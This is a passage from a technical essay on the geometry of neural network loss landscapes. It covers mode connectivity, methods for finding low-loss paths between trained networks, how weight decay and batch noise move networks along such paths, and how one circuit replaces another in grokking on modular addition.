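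As in the XOR case, this wall depends on the network having no spare units. In wide enough networks, all the perfect solutions form one connected set. Zhang and colleagues prove that the solutions each optimiser favours also form a connected set if the network is wide enough. For Muon, their proof requires a width of four times the number of different patterns in which a unit can respond to the training examples, and there can be far more patterns than examples. But they show that the sets favoured by the two optimisers may still not touch, depending on the data and the strength of the weight decay. In that case, a path of perfect solutions still connects the two sets, but it has to leave one before it enters the other.

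These results are about which paths exist in parameter space, but training may not be able to follow all of them. Baturin cites work by Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino on relu networks with one hidden layer, in which certain combinations of weights stay constant throughout idealised gradient descent. The settings that share the same values of these combinations can form disconnected pieces, so gradient descent may be unable to reach a solution even when a low-loss path leads there.

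## Searches for low-loss paths between trained networks

The theorems guarantee paths only in networks far wider than the ones people normally train. For ordinary networks, researchers train two from different seeds and search for a low-loss path between them. Such searches have often succeeded, and the finding is called mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a trained network with low loss. Linear mode connectivity is the stricter case, in which the straight line between the two networks has no loss barrier.

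### Bending a straight line

Two groups published search methods in 2018. Garipov and colleagues, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, fitted a curve with a movable bend. The bend is a third setting of all the network's parameters. If θ1 and θ2 are the two trained networks and β is the bend, the point at position t along the curve is

- (1 − t)² θ1 + 2t(1 − t) β + t² θ2

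The search goes like this:

1. Put the bend halfway between the two networks, which makes the curve a straight line.
2. Pick a random t between 0 and 1 and compute the loss of the network at that point on the curve.
3. Use gradient descent to move the bend a little in the direction that lowers this loss. The two ends stay fixed.
4. Repeat with new values of t until the loss is low along the whole curve.

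A two-parameter example shows why one bend can be enough to avoid high loss. Suppose the loss is (w1² + w2² − 1)², which is zero on a circle of radius 1, and the two networks are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The straight line between them passes through the centre, where the loss is 1. A quadratic Bézier curve with its control point at (0, 2) stays close to the top half of the circle, and its loss never exceeds 1/16.

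*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler et al.) uses the nudged elastic band, a method from chemistry for tracing how a molecule gets from one stable arrangement to another. The search starts with a chain of intermediate networks, called pivots, on the straight line between the two trained networks. Each pivot moves to reduce its loss, but only at right angles to the chain, because otherwise it would slide down to one of the ends. The automated version, AutoNEB, adds pivots where the loss between neighbours is still too high, and continues until the chain goes around the barrier.

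Both groups reported low-loss paths between image classifiers. Many of these experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The highest training losses along the paths were about 0.02 for Garipov and colleagues and 0.03 for Draxler and colleagues. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on this task, and a well-trained one about 0.01. These results made mode connectivity widely accepted and are probably the best-known evidence that low-loss paths are abundant.

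### A second look at the founding results

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues retried both methods in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) and had trouble with each. They ran AutoNEB four times with the original code and settings. The highest loss along each path was between 0.5 and 1.6, so no run found a low-loss path. This is a poor result, even though Draxler and colleagues had said that the method doesn't always succeed.

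The problem with the curve-fitting results is that the networks at the ends of a curve may have started from the same weights. The training script that Garipov and colleagues released uses a seed of 1 unless the user changes it, so running it twice as instructed produces two networks with the same starting weights. Tian and colleagues did this and compared the trained networks layer by layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity ranged from 0.45 to 0.98. For a network trained with a different seed, it was close to zero in every layer. When they fitted a curve between two networks with different seeds, the loss along it rose above 1.15.

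They conclude that the published curves joined only networks that were already close together. The default setting makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, since Garipov and colleagues may have changed the seed for their own experiments, and the new test covered only one pair of networks. The evidence is clearer for the paper's ImageNet example, where both networks had been fine-tuned (trained further) from the same pretrained network and so were never independent.

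### Moving one layer at a time

Tian and colleagues' method, Low-Loss Path Finding, moves from one network's weights to the other's in small steps and brings the loss back down after each step. It builds on an observation by Adilova and colleagues that changing only one layer at a time can sometimes avoid a loss barrier between two networks.

The method also has to stop the weights from shrinking. The weights of independently trained networks are nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities between about −0.01 and 0.04 in one pair. Halfway between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the length is only 71% of what it was at the ends, and the variance of the weights (their average squared distance from their mean) has halved. Since the mean is close to zero, keeping a layer's variance fixed keeps the layer at a fixed distance from the origin, on the surface of a sphere. The steps are:

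1. Move the chosen layers slightly towards their values in the destination network.
2. Rescale the weights in each of these layers to restore the original variance.
3. Train the network on ordinary batches of data until the loss is back below a limit, or until a maximum number of steps.
4. Rescale again, record the result as the next point on the path, and repeat.

The search starts by moving the weights of a few layers and gradually adds the other layers, usually in the order data flows through the network, until all of them are moving. If the two networks were trained with different learning rates or weight decay, their weights may have different variances. The method then first shrinks one network's weights towards zero, retraining as it goes, until their variance matches that of the other network's weights.

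Each part of the method matters. When Tian and colleagues moved all the layers of a ResNet-18 (a common image classifier) at once, the search stalled at a barrier. Without the training step the loss exceeded 4, and without the rescaling it rose to about 0.2.

With the full method, the highest loss on the path was about 0.04, and extra tuning and computation brought it below 0.006. The method also worked on newer types of network, including CCT, a small transformer for images. For ResNet-18, CCT and one other architecture, the researchers repeated the search at least ten times with different pairs of networks, and the loss stayed below 0.1 throughout. Because the path consists of separate points, there could be barriers between them, but the researchers checked 50 positions between each pair of neighbouring points on a CCT path and found none.

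Researchers choose what counts as a "low" loss, so it helps to convert losses into probabilities. The classification loss is the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. A loss of L therefore means that the geometric mean of p is e^(−L).

| Search on CIFAR-10 | Highest loss along the path | Typical probability of the right answer at that point |
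|---|---|---|
| Curve fitting, as first reported | 0.022 | 98% |
| AutoNEB, as first reported | 0.032 | 97% |
| AutoNEB, four runs by Tian and colleagues | 0.52 to 1.65 | 60% to 19% |
| Curve fitting between different seeds, one run by Tian and colleagues | above 1.15 | below 32% |
| Layer by layer, ResNet-18 | 0.04, or 0.006 after tuning | 96%, or 99.4% |
| Guessing among ten classes | 2.3 | 10% |

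Tian and colleagues suggest, based on their consistent results, that gradient descent may always produce networks in one connected low-loss region, whatever the seed or training settings. They offer this as a hypothesis about the kinds of network and data they studied, and say that no existing theory supports it in general. It can't hold for every pair of solutions in a network with no spare units, because no low-loss path joins XOR networks A and B at width 2. The two results are compatible, since the image classifiers had millions of parameters and presumably plenty of spare capacity.

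Only the training loss stays constant along these paths. On the ResNet-18 paths, the loss on test images rose in the middle and fell again towards the destination. Some networks on the path therefore handle new photographs worse than the networks at either end, although they all fit the training photographs.

### Generators, captions and modular addition

Until recently, nearly all searches used image classifiers. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) applied the layer-by-layer method to a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step, and to NanoCLIP, which learns to match photographs with their captions.

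These networks needed their layers moved in a different order. The diffusion model compresses an image and then expands it, with direct links between layers that work at the same scale. Yao and colleagues moved linked layers in the same phase of the search, starting with the outermost. NanoCLIP has one part for images and another for text, so they alternated between the two. They also replaced plain gradient descent in the repair step with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter.

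The training loss stayed below 0.04 for the diffusion model and below 0.09 for NanoCLIP. AutoNEB reached 0.17 and 6.69 respectively, and NanoCLIP's training accuracy fell to 5% at the worst point on AutoNEB's path. These losses measure different things from the classification loss above, so they aren't comparable with the figures in the table. The researchers report one pair of networks of each kind, which is weak evidence for a general claim, although the searches took 59 and 77 hours on one graphics processor.

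Yao and colleagues then had 41 networks along the diffusion path generate 1,000 images each, starting from the same random noise. They scored the images with the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones. Images from the middle of the path were generally worse than those from the ends, even though the training loss was about the same. The ResNet-18 paths showed a similar pattern, with the networks in between doing equally well on the training task but worse on a related measure.

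The most interesting search for the question of different circuits uses modular addition, because researchers know so much about how networks do that task. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (October 2026), Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues joined pairs of independently trained two-layer transformers that add numbers modulo 97. Along the paths, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and the accuracy above 99.85%, so no network on a path got more than 14 of the 9,409 possible questions wrong. Ten repetitions gave nearly the same result.

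The paper doesn't report which frequencies each network had learned, so we don't know whether the networks used different circuits. But with p = 97 there are 48 frequencies to choose from, and more than 1.7 million ways to choose five of them. If different seeds lead to these sets with roughly equal probability, two independently trained networks will almost never have the same set. A path between them would then have to replace the circuits for one set of frequencies with circuits for another while still getting almost every answer right. That would be good evidence for premise 2, at least if different frequencies are enough to make two solutions dissimilar. Someone could check whether this happens, with fairly little compute, by measuring the frequencies at points along one of these paths.

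### An account of grokking based on connected regions

The October 2026 paper uses these paths to explain grokking. In its account, the training questions and the held-out questions each have their own low-loss region in parameter space. A network that has only memorised the training questions is in the first region but outside the second. Grokking happens when such a network later reaches the overlap between the two. The network keeps moving because its training loss isn't zero yet. In one run, the loss fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002 after the network was answering every training question correctly.

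To test the account, Tian and colleagues changed which questions they held back from training. Since a + b equals b + a, each question has a mirror image, and they always either trained on both or held both back. The training set was as large as before, but the networks did not grok in any of ten runs. When only 60% of the mirrored questions were kept together, the networks grokked again.

This striking result can be explained without the geometry. A random half of the questions includes at least one version of about 75% of the distinct sums. The training half of the mirrored split includes only 50%, about as many as a random 30% of the questions, which is also too few for grokking. The paper argues that the information in the training set matters more than its size. Calling the two regions "misaligned" adds little to saying that a network can fit one set of questions without fitting the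 other. The connectivity result doesn't depend on this explanation. Tian and colleagues conjecture that the whole low-loss region is connected, which ten successful searches support but don't prove.

### Reordering the neurons

Reordering a network's hidden neurons doesn't change what it computes, but it can change the loss along the straight line to another network. Halfway between XOR network A and a copy with its two hidden units swapped, each unit's incoming weights are the average of those for "x1 without x2" and "x2 without x1". These weights cancel, so the network outputs 0 for every input and its mean squared error is 0.5. Swapping the units back first removes this loss barrier.

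Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most barriers on straight lines between independently trained networks are of this kind, and disappear once the neurons of one network are reordered to match the other's. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth and colleagues developed practical ways to do this reordering. One of them, activation matching, runs both networks on the same data and pairs the neurons that respond most alike. After a good match, researchers can average the two networks' weights and get a working network. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), extends the idea to several networks at once by aligning them all to a shared arrangement, so none of them has to serve as the reference.

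Reordering neurons can remove a barrier only if each neuron in one network has a rough counterpart in the other. A and B have no such match, so swapping B's neurons didn't help. A barrier that remains after reordering may therefore mean that two networks work differently, but it could also mean that the matching algorithm missed the best order.

The successful reorderings are therefore problematic as evidence for the footnote, because two networks with a straight low-loss path between them after reordering probably have much the same circuits. That would support overdetermination, not premise 2.

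### Networks that rely on different clues

To test whether paths join dissimilar solutions, a researcher needs two networks known to be dissimilar. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) defines dissimilarity by what a network relies on. For example, an image classifier might recognise a cow by its shape or by the grass behind it, and changing the grass shows which it relies on.

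Under their definition, a network is invariant to a change in the input, such as a random new background, if the change doesn't raise its average loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of changes. Two networks that recognise shapes with entirely different circuits would therefore count as similar, so the definition doesn't quite match Hebbar and Hubinger's notion of dissimilar solutions. It also depends on which changes someone thinks to test. But networks that respond differently to the same change must differ somewhere inside, so any two that are dissimilar by this definition compute their answers in different ways.

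Lubana and colleagues created their own clues so that they could control them. They added a box, three pixels by three, to CIFAR-10 images, and its position indicated the type of object. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the colour of the box gave one digit of the class number and its position gave the other. In a third data set, they joined each photograph to a picture of an item of clothing that corresponded to the photograph's class. Networks pick up such clues very easily. When the box was always present and always right, the networks relied on it alone.

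The main experiment compared a ResNet-18 trained on images with the box and one trained on images without it. Both did well on images with the box, because the second network ignored it. The researchers also tested them on images with no box, with the box in a random position, and with a box that matched the label but a photograph of something else. The results confirmed that the first network used the box and the second used the photograph.

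The researchers then searched for curves of the kind Garipov and colleagues used, and found ones with a single bend that joined the two networks without a barrier. Straight lines between them had barriers, even after activation matching. The curves are the most direct evidence for premise 2 in networks of a realistic design, because the two networks are known to solve the task differently. The result also fits the XOR example, where A and B at width 3 can be joined by a path but not by a straight line.

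The answers on altered images must change along such a curve, since the network at one end gets images with a misplaced box right and the network at the other end gets them wrong. Somewhere in between, the network must switch from using the photograph to using the box.

However, the experiment doesn't support premise 1, because the researchers ensured that the two networks would be dissimilar by training them on different data. A network trained on images with a reliable box learns to use the box. The network that ignores the box also works on those images, but ordinary training on them wouldn't have found it.

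Lubana and colleagues also state a general result, that a path between dissimilar solutions must exist if the network has enough parameters. They derive it from two existing theorems. One is Nguyen's, which for CIFAR-10 would require more than 50,000 units in one layer. It also doesn't cover ResNet-18, which is a convolutional network and applies the same small filters all over an image. The other, from *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, assumes only one factorisation at the smallest width, which fits poorly with a claim about dissimilar solutions. For the networks in the experiments, the evidence for a path is therefore the curve that the search found, not the general result.

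### What straight lines reveal about fine-tuning

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks are mechanistically dissimilar if the straight line between them crosses a loss barrier that no symmetry of the architecture, such as reordering neurons, can remove. They prove this for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data and test it on larger networks by fine-tuning.

In one experiment, networks trained on images with boxes and then for 100 more epochs on images without them. With a small or medium learning rate, a straight low-loss path usually still connected the fine-tuned network to the original, and the fine-tuned network still relied on the box when one was present. With a large learning rate, a loss barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned one stopped using the box. A barrier also appeared, even at a small learning rate, when the box had perfectly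 predicted the label in the first phase. The original network had then learned nothing about the photographs, so it had to learn a new solution during fine-tuning.

This suggested a way to remove an unwanted clue, which they call connectivity-based fine-tuning. It needs a small set of clean images, 2,500 in their tests, and adds two terms to the usual loss:

- The barrier term picks a random point on the straight line between the current network and the original and pushes the loss there up towards 1. This drives the network away from anything that a straight low-loss path connects to the original.
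- The invariance term makes the network's internal representation of each class, averaged over many images, the same with and without the clue.

The table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate. A network that ignores the clue should do about equally well in the first two columns of results. In the last column, where only the clue indicates the correct class, it should do no better than chance, which is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100.

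| Data and share of original training images with the clue | Fine-tuning | No clue | Clue randomised | Photograph randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% | Ordinary | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | Ordinary | 25.2% | 9.8% | 57.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | Connectivity-based | 28.5% | 23.2% | 46.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the method almost completely removed the network's reliance on the clue. After ordinary fine-tuning, the network did well on clean images but followed a misplaced box most of the time. On CIFAR-100, the new method helped much less, and the network still identified the class from the clue alone in 46% of cases. The success on CIFAR-10 fits the conjecture but isn't a clean test of it, because the invariance term directly rewards the intended result. Removing each term in turn showed that both were needed.

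A straight low-loss path between a fine-tuned network and its original does not by itself show that the two work in the same way, though weight averaging seems to suggest that they do. *Model soups* (Wortsman et al., 2022) showed that averaging the weights of several models fine-tuned from one pretrained model can improve accuracy. The average of two models is the midpoint of the straight line between them, so it can work well only if there is little barrier there. If connected networks did work in the same way, fine-tuning would mostly preserve what pretraining had built, and separate fine-tuning runs would produce similar networks.

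But the conjecture is only that networks separated by a barrier are dissimilar. The inference about fine-tuning depends on the converse, that networks without a barrier are similar, and Lubana and colleagues point out exceptions to this. In a purely linear model, the straight path between any two perfect solutions has no barrier, whichever clues the solutions use. They think dissimilar networks can be linearly connected only if the clues they use are about equally complex. Their experiments with boxes fit the inference but don't test this exception, because a box is much simpler than a photograph.

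The conjecture itself may also have exceptions. Two modular-addition networks with different frequencies give the same output for every possible input, so no change to the inputs could show that they are dissimilar. But the neurons in one would have no good counterparts in the other, and the straight line between the networks would probably cross a barrier.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja and colleagues (2023) found barriers where the argument from averaging suggests there should be none. They fine-tuned many copies of one pretrained language model on the same data. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model can often answer correctly by checking whether they share most of their words, but that shortcut fails on pairs such as "The judge thanked the actor" and "The actor thanked the judge".

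The fine-tuned models fell into clusters. Straight lines between models in the same cluster had no loss barrier, but lines between clusters did. On specially designed sentence pairs, models in one cluster behaved as if word order didn't matter, while those in another used heuristics based on syntax. Lubana and colleagues learned of this work while doing their own and regard it as support for their conjecture from a different kind of data.

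Unlike the averaging results, this is evidence for path dependence. The models shared the same pretraining and the same fine-tuning data, yet chance in fine-tuning still affected which shortcut they used. Juneja and colleagues found barriers along straight lines between the clusters, but curved paths may still connect them, since Lubana and colleagues found curves where straight lines failed. Even if such paths exist, fine-tuning didn't bring the models together along them.

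### The search knows where it is going

All three search methods require both trained networks from the start. Curve fitting and AutoNEB keep the two networks fixed as endpoints and adjust the path between them, and the layer-by-layer method starts at one network and moves towards the other at every step. Training has no target network to move towards. From any point on a low-loss path, a network could change in millions of other ways that also keep the loss low, and nothing in the loss distinguishes the direction that leads to a particular other solution.

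The layer-by-layer search also does things that training never does, such as choosing which layers should move and rescaling their weights after every step. Tian and colleagues estimate that joining two ResNet-18s this way took the equivalent of 3,584 to 35,840 passes through the training data, whereas training each network took only 30. A path that takes more than a hundred times as many passes to find as a network takes to train may be irrelevant to what happens in a normal training run.

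The loss also rises along some of these paths. If the loss limit is 0.04 and the networks at either end have a loss of about 0.01, the path has a small barrier, and plain gradient descent won't climb even a small one. The noise from random batches might carry a network over it, depending on how steeply the loss rises on either side.

The claim that low-loss paths are "abundant" also remains untested. A successful search finds one path, and we can't infer from it how many others exist. The theory of connected regions suggests that infinitely many others lie near it, but those could all be small variations on a single route.

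Failed searches are even harder to interpret. Tian and colleagues trained nearly 40 image transformers, and AutoNEB failed to join one pair of them. The layer-by-layer method then joined the same pair with a highest loss of just under 0.3, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 74% for the right answer. AutoNEB's failure alone would have suggested that the two networks were in separate valleys. It is debatable whether the path that was found counts as low-loss, and a third method might find a lower one. Showing that no low-loss path connects two solutions requires a proof that covers every possible route, like the one for A and B, and nobody has such a proof for a pair of large trained networks.

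## Whether training moves along low-loss paths

On a perfectly flat path, the gradient is zero and plain gradient descent leaves the network where it is.

Most training runs never come to rest like that. Classifiers and language models usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which gets close to zero without reaching it, so a small gradient remains. Training usually also includes weight decay and noise from random batches. Both can move a network a long way after it has fitted its training data. But they favour some parts of parameter space over others, so whether they help a network change solutions or stop it from doing so depends on the loss landscape.

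### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. For plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding c/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where c is the strength of the weight decay. When the loss is flat along a path, this added term still pushes the weights along it, toward a smaller sum of squares.

The two XOR networks show how this can work. A relu unit's contribution stays the same if its incoming weights and bias double and its output weight halves, so weight decay first brings each unit to its cheapest scale. Leaving out the biases, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is 5.66 for network A and 8.49 for network B. With four hidden units, a path of zero loss joins them by gradually shifting the output from one pair of units to the other. If every unit stays at its cheapest scale, the sum falls steadily on the way from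 B to A and is 7.07 at the midpoint. Weight decay therefore gives B a downhill route to A. (B does need a small nudge to get started, because units whose weights are all exactly zero have no gradient.)

On the path with three hidden units, going from B towards A, the sum rises from 8.49 to 9.66 before falling to 5.66, so weight decay would push a network that had started along this path back to B. The fourth unit matters because it allows a path that weight decay favours. The loss is zero all along both paths, so a search based only on the loss wouldn't detect this difference.

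*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) has an even simpler example, a model that multiplies three inputs by three weights and adds the results. Its only training example has the input (1, 1, 1) and a target of 3, so any three weights that add up to 3 fit it perfectly, and these solutions form a plane. Suppose one run first reaches the plane at (4, 0, −1) and another at (0, 0, 3). For the new input (1, 0, 0), the first model outputs 4 and the second outputs 0. Weight decay then moves both models in a straight line towards (1, 1, 1), the point on the plane with the smallest sum of squares, and both outputs for the new input end up close to 1. In this model, the drift erases the effect of where each run first reached the plane, as the argument for low path dependence requires.

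Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that something similar happens for a broad class of losses when weight decay is very weak. Training has two phases:

1. The network follows almost the same course as it would without weight decay, until it reaches a set of solutions.
2. After a time of about 1/c, it begins to drift along that set, always in the direction that reduces the sum of squared weights fastest.

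So halving the weight decay roughly doubles the wait. The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth, which excludes ReLU networks, and that the weights stay bounded, which excludes classifiers that can fit their data perfectly. It also assumes that the solutions form a smooth surface on which every point is a local minimum.

Even when the assumptions hold, the network stays on the connected piece of the surface it first reached. The plane in the three-weight example has a single lowest point, but a curved set of solutions can have several, and early training may then determine which one a run reaches. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the drift improves performance on new inputs. Boursier and colleagues point out that smaller weights often go with better generalisation, but that is a separate, empirical claim.

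### How noise creates a force on a flat path

Noise makes a network wander unevenly along a flat path if the loss rises more steeply on either side of the path in some places than in others, even though the noise has no preferred direction.

Suppose that y measures the position along a path and x the distance from it, and that the loss is

- V = ½ g(y) x²

The loss is zero everywhere on the path, where x = 0. The curvature g(y) is the steepness of the walls at position y. Noise of strength T keeps knocking the network off the path, and the loss keeps pulling it back. If the movement across the path is much faster than the movement along it, the effect on y follows in three steps:

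1. At a given y, the average value of x² settles at T/g(y). The network strays less where the walls are steeper.
2. Off the path, the loss has a slope along y, equal to ½ g′(y) x², where g′(y) is the rate at which the curvature changes.
3. Averaging over x gives a slope of ½ T g′(y)/g(y), which is the slope of (T/2) ln g(y).

The network therefore moves along the path as if the floor had a height of (T/2) ln g(y), and this entropic force makes it drift towards places with lower curvature. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) derives the force from the same loss but gives the height as T ln g(y), because it omits a factor of ½ from the slope. In the long run, the chance of finding the network at a given x and y is proportional to e^(−V/T). Adding this up over all x gives a chance of being at y that is proportional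 to 1/√g(y), which matches the smaller height, (T/2) ln g(y).

So if the curvature quadruples, the network spends half as much time there. That is a mild effect, but a large network has many steep directions, and their effects multiply. If the curvature quadruples in 20 directions at once, the network is 2^20 times less likely to be there, or about a million. (The printed formula would give 4^20, about a trillion.)

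These odds don't depend on T. More noise makes it easier to get over a barrier in the loss, because random movement more often carries the network to the top. But at a hump of curvature, more noise strengthens the push back as much as the random movement, so the network moves faster but is no more likely to be on top of the hump.

Extra dimensions can add low-loss paths, but each one is also another direction in which the loss might rise steeply around a path, so training may almost never take a path even if its loss is zero. The number of paths could offset this, since a million equally steep-sided paths would make up for a one-in-a-million chance of taking each.

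### Curvature along paths between image classifiers

Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this effect in real networks. They trained Wide ResNets, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and used AutoNEB to join pairs of them. The loss along the paths was often slightly lower than at the ends, whereas Tian and colleagues had met high loss in all four of their runs with the same method.

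The curvature rose sharply away from the trained networks, whether Di Carlo and colleagues measured it in the most curved direction or summed it over all directions. On one path, they also used 1,024 training images to estimate many of the largest curvatures separately, and all of them were higher in the middle. When many curvatures are higher at once, their effects multiply. The loss dropped between the first two points of the path and then stayed about the same while the curvature kept rising, so a falling loss doesn't explain the rise.

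To see whether the curvature pushes networks along the path, they started networks partway along it and trained them further. Ordinary training soon took the networks off the path, so they used a modified version that repeatedly takes 15 ordinary steps and then moves the network back to the nearest point on the path. The networks drifted towards the nearest end of the path, and those that started further from it took longer. Near the end, they kept moving towards it even though the loss rose slightly.

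The drift also responded to training settings much as an entropic force should. The strength of the noise is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, and networks returned faster with higher learning rates and smaller batches. They also returned faster with Adam or momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) than with plain stochastic gradient descent.

Di Carlo and colleagues found that the time a network takes to return grew roughly exponentially with batch size. Under the simple formula, the force is inversely proportional to batch size, so doubling the batch should double the time. The slope in the loss might explain the difference, since it pulls the other way and would cancel a larger share of the force as the noise got weaker.

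Di Carlo and colleagues found similar humps in curvature between much closer networks, which had shared the first part of their training. As the shared part got longer, the loss barrier on the straight line between the two networks shrank and soon almost disappeared, but the hump in curvature persisted for longer. This held for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and for larger networks on CIFAR-100. They conclude that the loss determines which broad region a network enters, while entropic forces matter more later, when the network settles in one part of that region.

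They say that a hump of curvature makes a crossing very unlikely but not impossible. They also warn that many low-loss paths connect any two networks and that their methods may favour certain kinds. The straight lines and the AutoNEB paths had similar humps, which makes this less of a concern, but neither method searches for low curvature, and one that did might find a flatter path.

Noisy training produced the networks at the ends of the path, while a path search produced the points between them. If noise favours low curvature, the ends should therefore be flatter. Part of the hump in curvature may also come from the length of the weights. AutoNEB starts from the straight line between the two networks, and if they are independent, the weights halfway along it are only about 71% as long as at the ends. Most layers of these classifiers are followed by normalisation, and in those layers, shrinking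 the weights to 71% doubles the curvature without changing what the network computes. The force would still be real, but it would have little to do with how different the two solutions are. The layer-by-layer search keeps the weights at a fixed length, so measuring the curvature along its paths would be a good test of this explanation.

The experiment with the modified training is also limited, because it only shows what happens to a network that has to stay near one particular path. Ordinary training left that path, so we don't know whether it would have returned to the same solution, reached another one or kept drifting.

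### Drift towards flatter solutions

Earlier work described the same force as moving networks. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, prove that noise makes a network drift along a set of solutions when the learning rate is very small. If the learning rate is η, the network settles near the set in about 1/η steps, but the drift takes about 1/η² steps to become significant. With η = 0.01, and ignoring constants, settling takes about 100 steps and significant drift takes about 10,000. A short run may therefore end before the drift has had much effect.

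The direction of the drift depends on the kind of noise. When the noise is equally strong in every direction, their main theorem gives the force derived above, but their corollary for this case again overstates it by a factor of two. They also consider label noise, a random error added to the target at every step. This noise is stronger in steeper directions, which exactly offsets the pull of the steeper walls, so the network strays equally far from the path everywhere. It then drifts towards a lower sum of curvatures instead of a lower sum of their logarithms.

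Label noise has no component along the path. In the limit of small steps, the network moves towards lower curvature without wandering randomly, so it never crosses even a small rise in curvature.

This drift wipes out the effect of the starting weights in a model that predicts a number from d inputs, of which only k matter, and gives each input a weight of the form u² − v². Li and colleagues prove that, with label noise, training finds the correct weights from almost any starting point, and that the number of examples it needs grows only as k ln d. Plain gradient descent from very large starting weights needs a number of examples proportional to d. If 5 of 10,000 inputs matter, k ln d is about 46. The runs all end up computing the same function by moving along a set of perfect solutions, which is a clear case of what Hebbar and Hubinger's footnote describes.

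Noise can bring runs together or keep them apart. An example in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) shows both. The model has two parameters, and its solutions form an ellipse. After reaching the ellipse, stochastic gradient descent slides along it towards the flatter solutions at the ends of the long axis. If the ellipse is twice as long as it is wide, the curvature is four times as high at the ends of the short axis as at the ends of the long axis.

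The ellipse has two flattest points, one at each end. Each run ends up at the flattest point in whichever half of the ellipse it reaches, however different the runs were at first. Two paths of zero loss along the ellipse join these points, but each path passes one of the sharpest places, and the drift always leads away from there. Whether the early history matters therefore depends on how many flat places the connected set contains. The model in Li and colleagues' proof has one, apart from changes of sign that don't affect the function, while measurements by Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that image classifiers have many.

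The same paper on Adam shows that Adam and stochastic gradient descent reduce different measures of sharpness, so runs with the two optimisers can reach the same set of solutions and then drift to different parts of it.

Real batch noise doesn't quite match either kind of noise in these derivations. It comes from differences between the examples' gradients, so it disappears wherever every example has a gradient of zero, as at XOR networks A and B. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) tested six ordinary settings, including the learning rate, batch size and dropout (switching off random units during training), and found that none of them acted like a temperature in physics, which requires noise that is equally strong everywhere and in every direction. Dong is an independent researcher who worked with fairly small models, but it was already well established that batch noise varies with place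 and direction. The figure of one in a million therefore illustrates how quickly the odds can fall and is not an estimate for a real network.

### Grokking as one circuit replacing another

In grokking, training does replace a solution that already fits the data. The best-studied case is modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible questions. The network soon answered all the training questions correctly, but it took about 10,000 epochs to do well on the others. By the end it used the Clock algorithm with five frequencies.

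Since they knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could go back and look for the Clock circuit at earlier points in training. They used two measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain. It falls as the Clock circuit gets better.
- Excluded loss is the loss when those five frequencies are removed. On the training questions, it rises as the network comes to depend on the Clock circuit instead of memorised answers.

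Both measures changed smoothly long before the jump in test accuracy. Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorisation, the formation of the Clock circuit, and a cleanup in which weight decay removes the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumps during the cleanup, after the Clock circuit has formed. Removing everything outside the five frequencies from the finished network slightly improved its performance, so by then little of the memorised solution remained.

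Noise from random batches can't have caused this, because every step used the whole training set. Weight decay seems to have been essential, since the networks in this set-up didn't grok without it or some other regularisation. Researchers still disagree about how far this applies to other set-ups. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) treats the drift towards smaller weights as the established cause of everything that changes after memorisation. But Boursier and colleagues point to several cases of grokking without weight decay. In classification tasks, for example, the leftover slope in the loss can cause grokking instead.

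In Nanda and colleagues' network, training built the Clock circuit gradually from early on, in the same weights that held the memorised answers. Most of each early step improved the memorising, and a small part improved the Clock circuit. This counts against a common picture of grokking, in which a network reaches a low-loss region by memorising the training data, then moves through it at random until it happens upon a way out. Millidge suggested in 2022 that grokking might be a random walk of this kind.

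Every added piece of circuitry changes how the network computes its answers, so I think that, on a strict definition, it did go through a long series of different solutions before it reached the last one. But that doesn't show that it took a random walk between them.

In the XOR path with four units, A's units grow while B's are still working, which shows how the two descriptions can both be true. A network with room for both circuits can change from one to the other this way without having to find a gap in a region of high loss. The transformer had plenty of room, with roughly 226,000 parameters for about 3,800 training questions. Large language models have far fewer parameters for each training example, so the result may not apply to them.

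It may not carry over to every small task either. A circuit can grow gradually only if a partly built version already lowers the loss. Dong trained small transformers on a task that required combining several earlier tokens, with 60 runs for each setting. In easy settings, the runs learned the task at nearly the same time. In the hardest, the waiting times were close to those of a random event that is equally likely to happen at any moment, however long one has already waited. Most of these networks used a shortcut that needs only two tokens. They had no earlier solution to replace, but replacing one circuit with another might depend just as much on luck if the new circuit is useless until it is complete.

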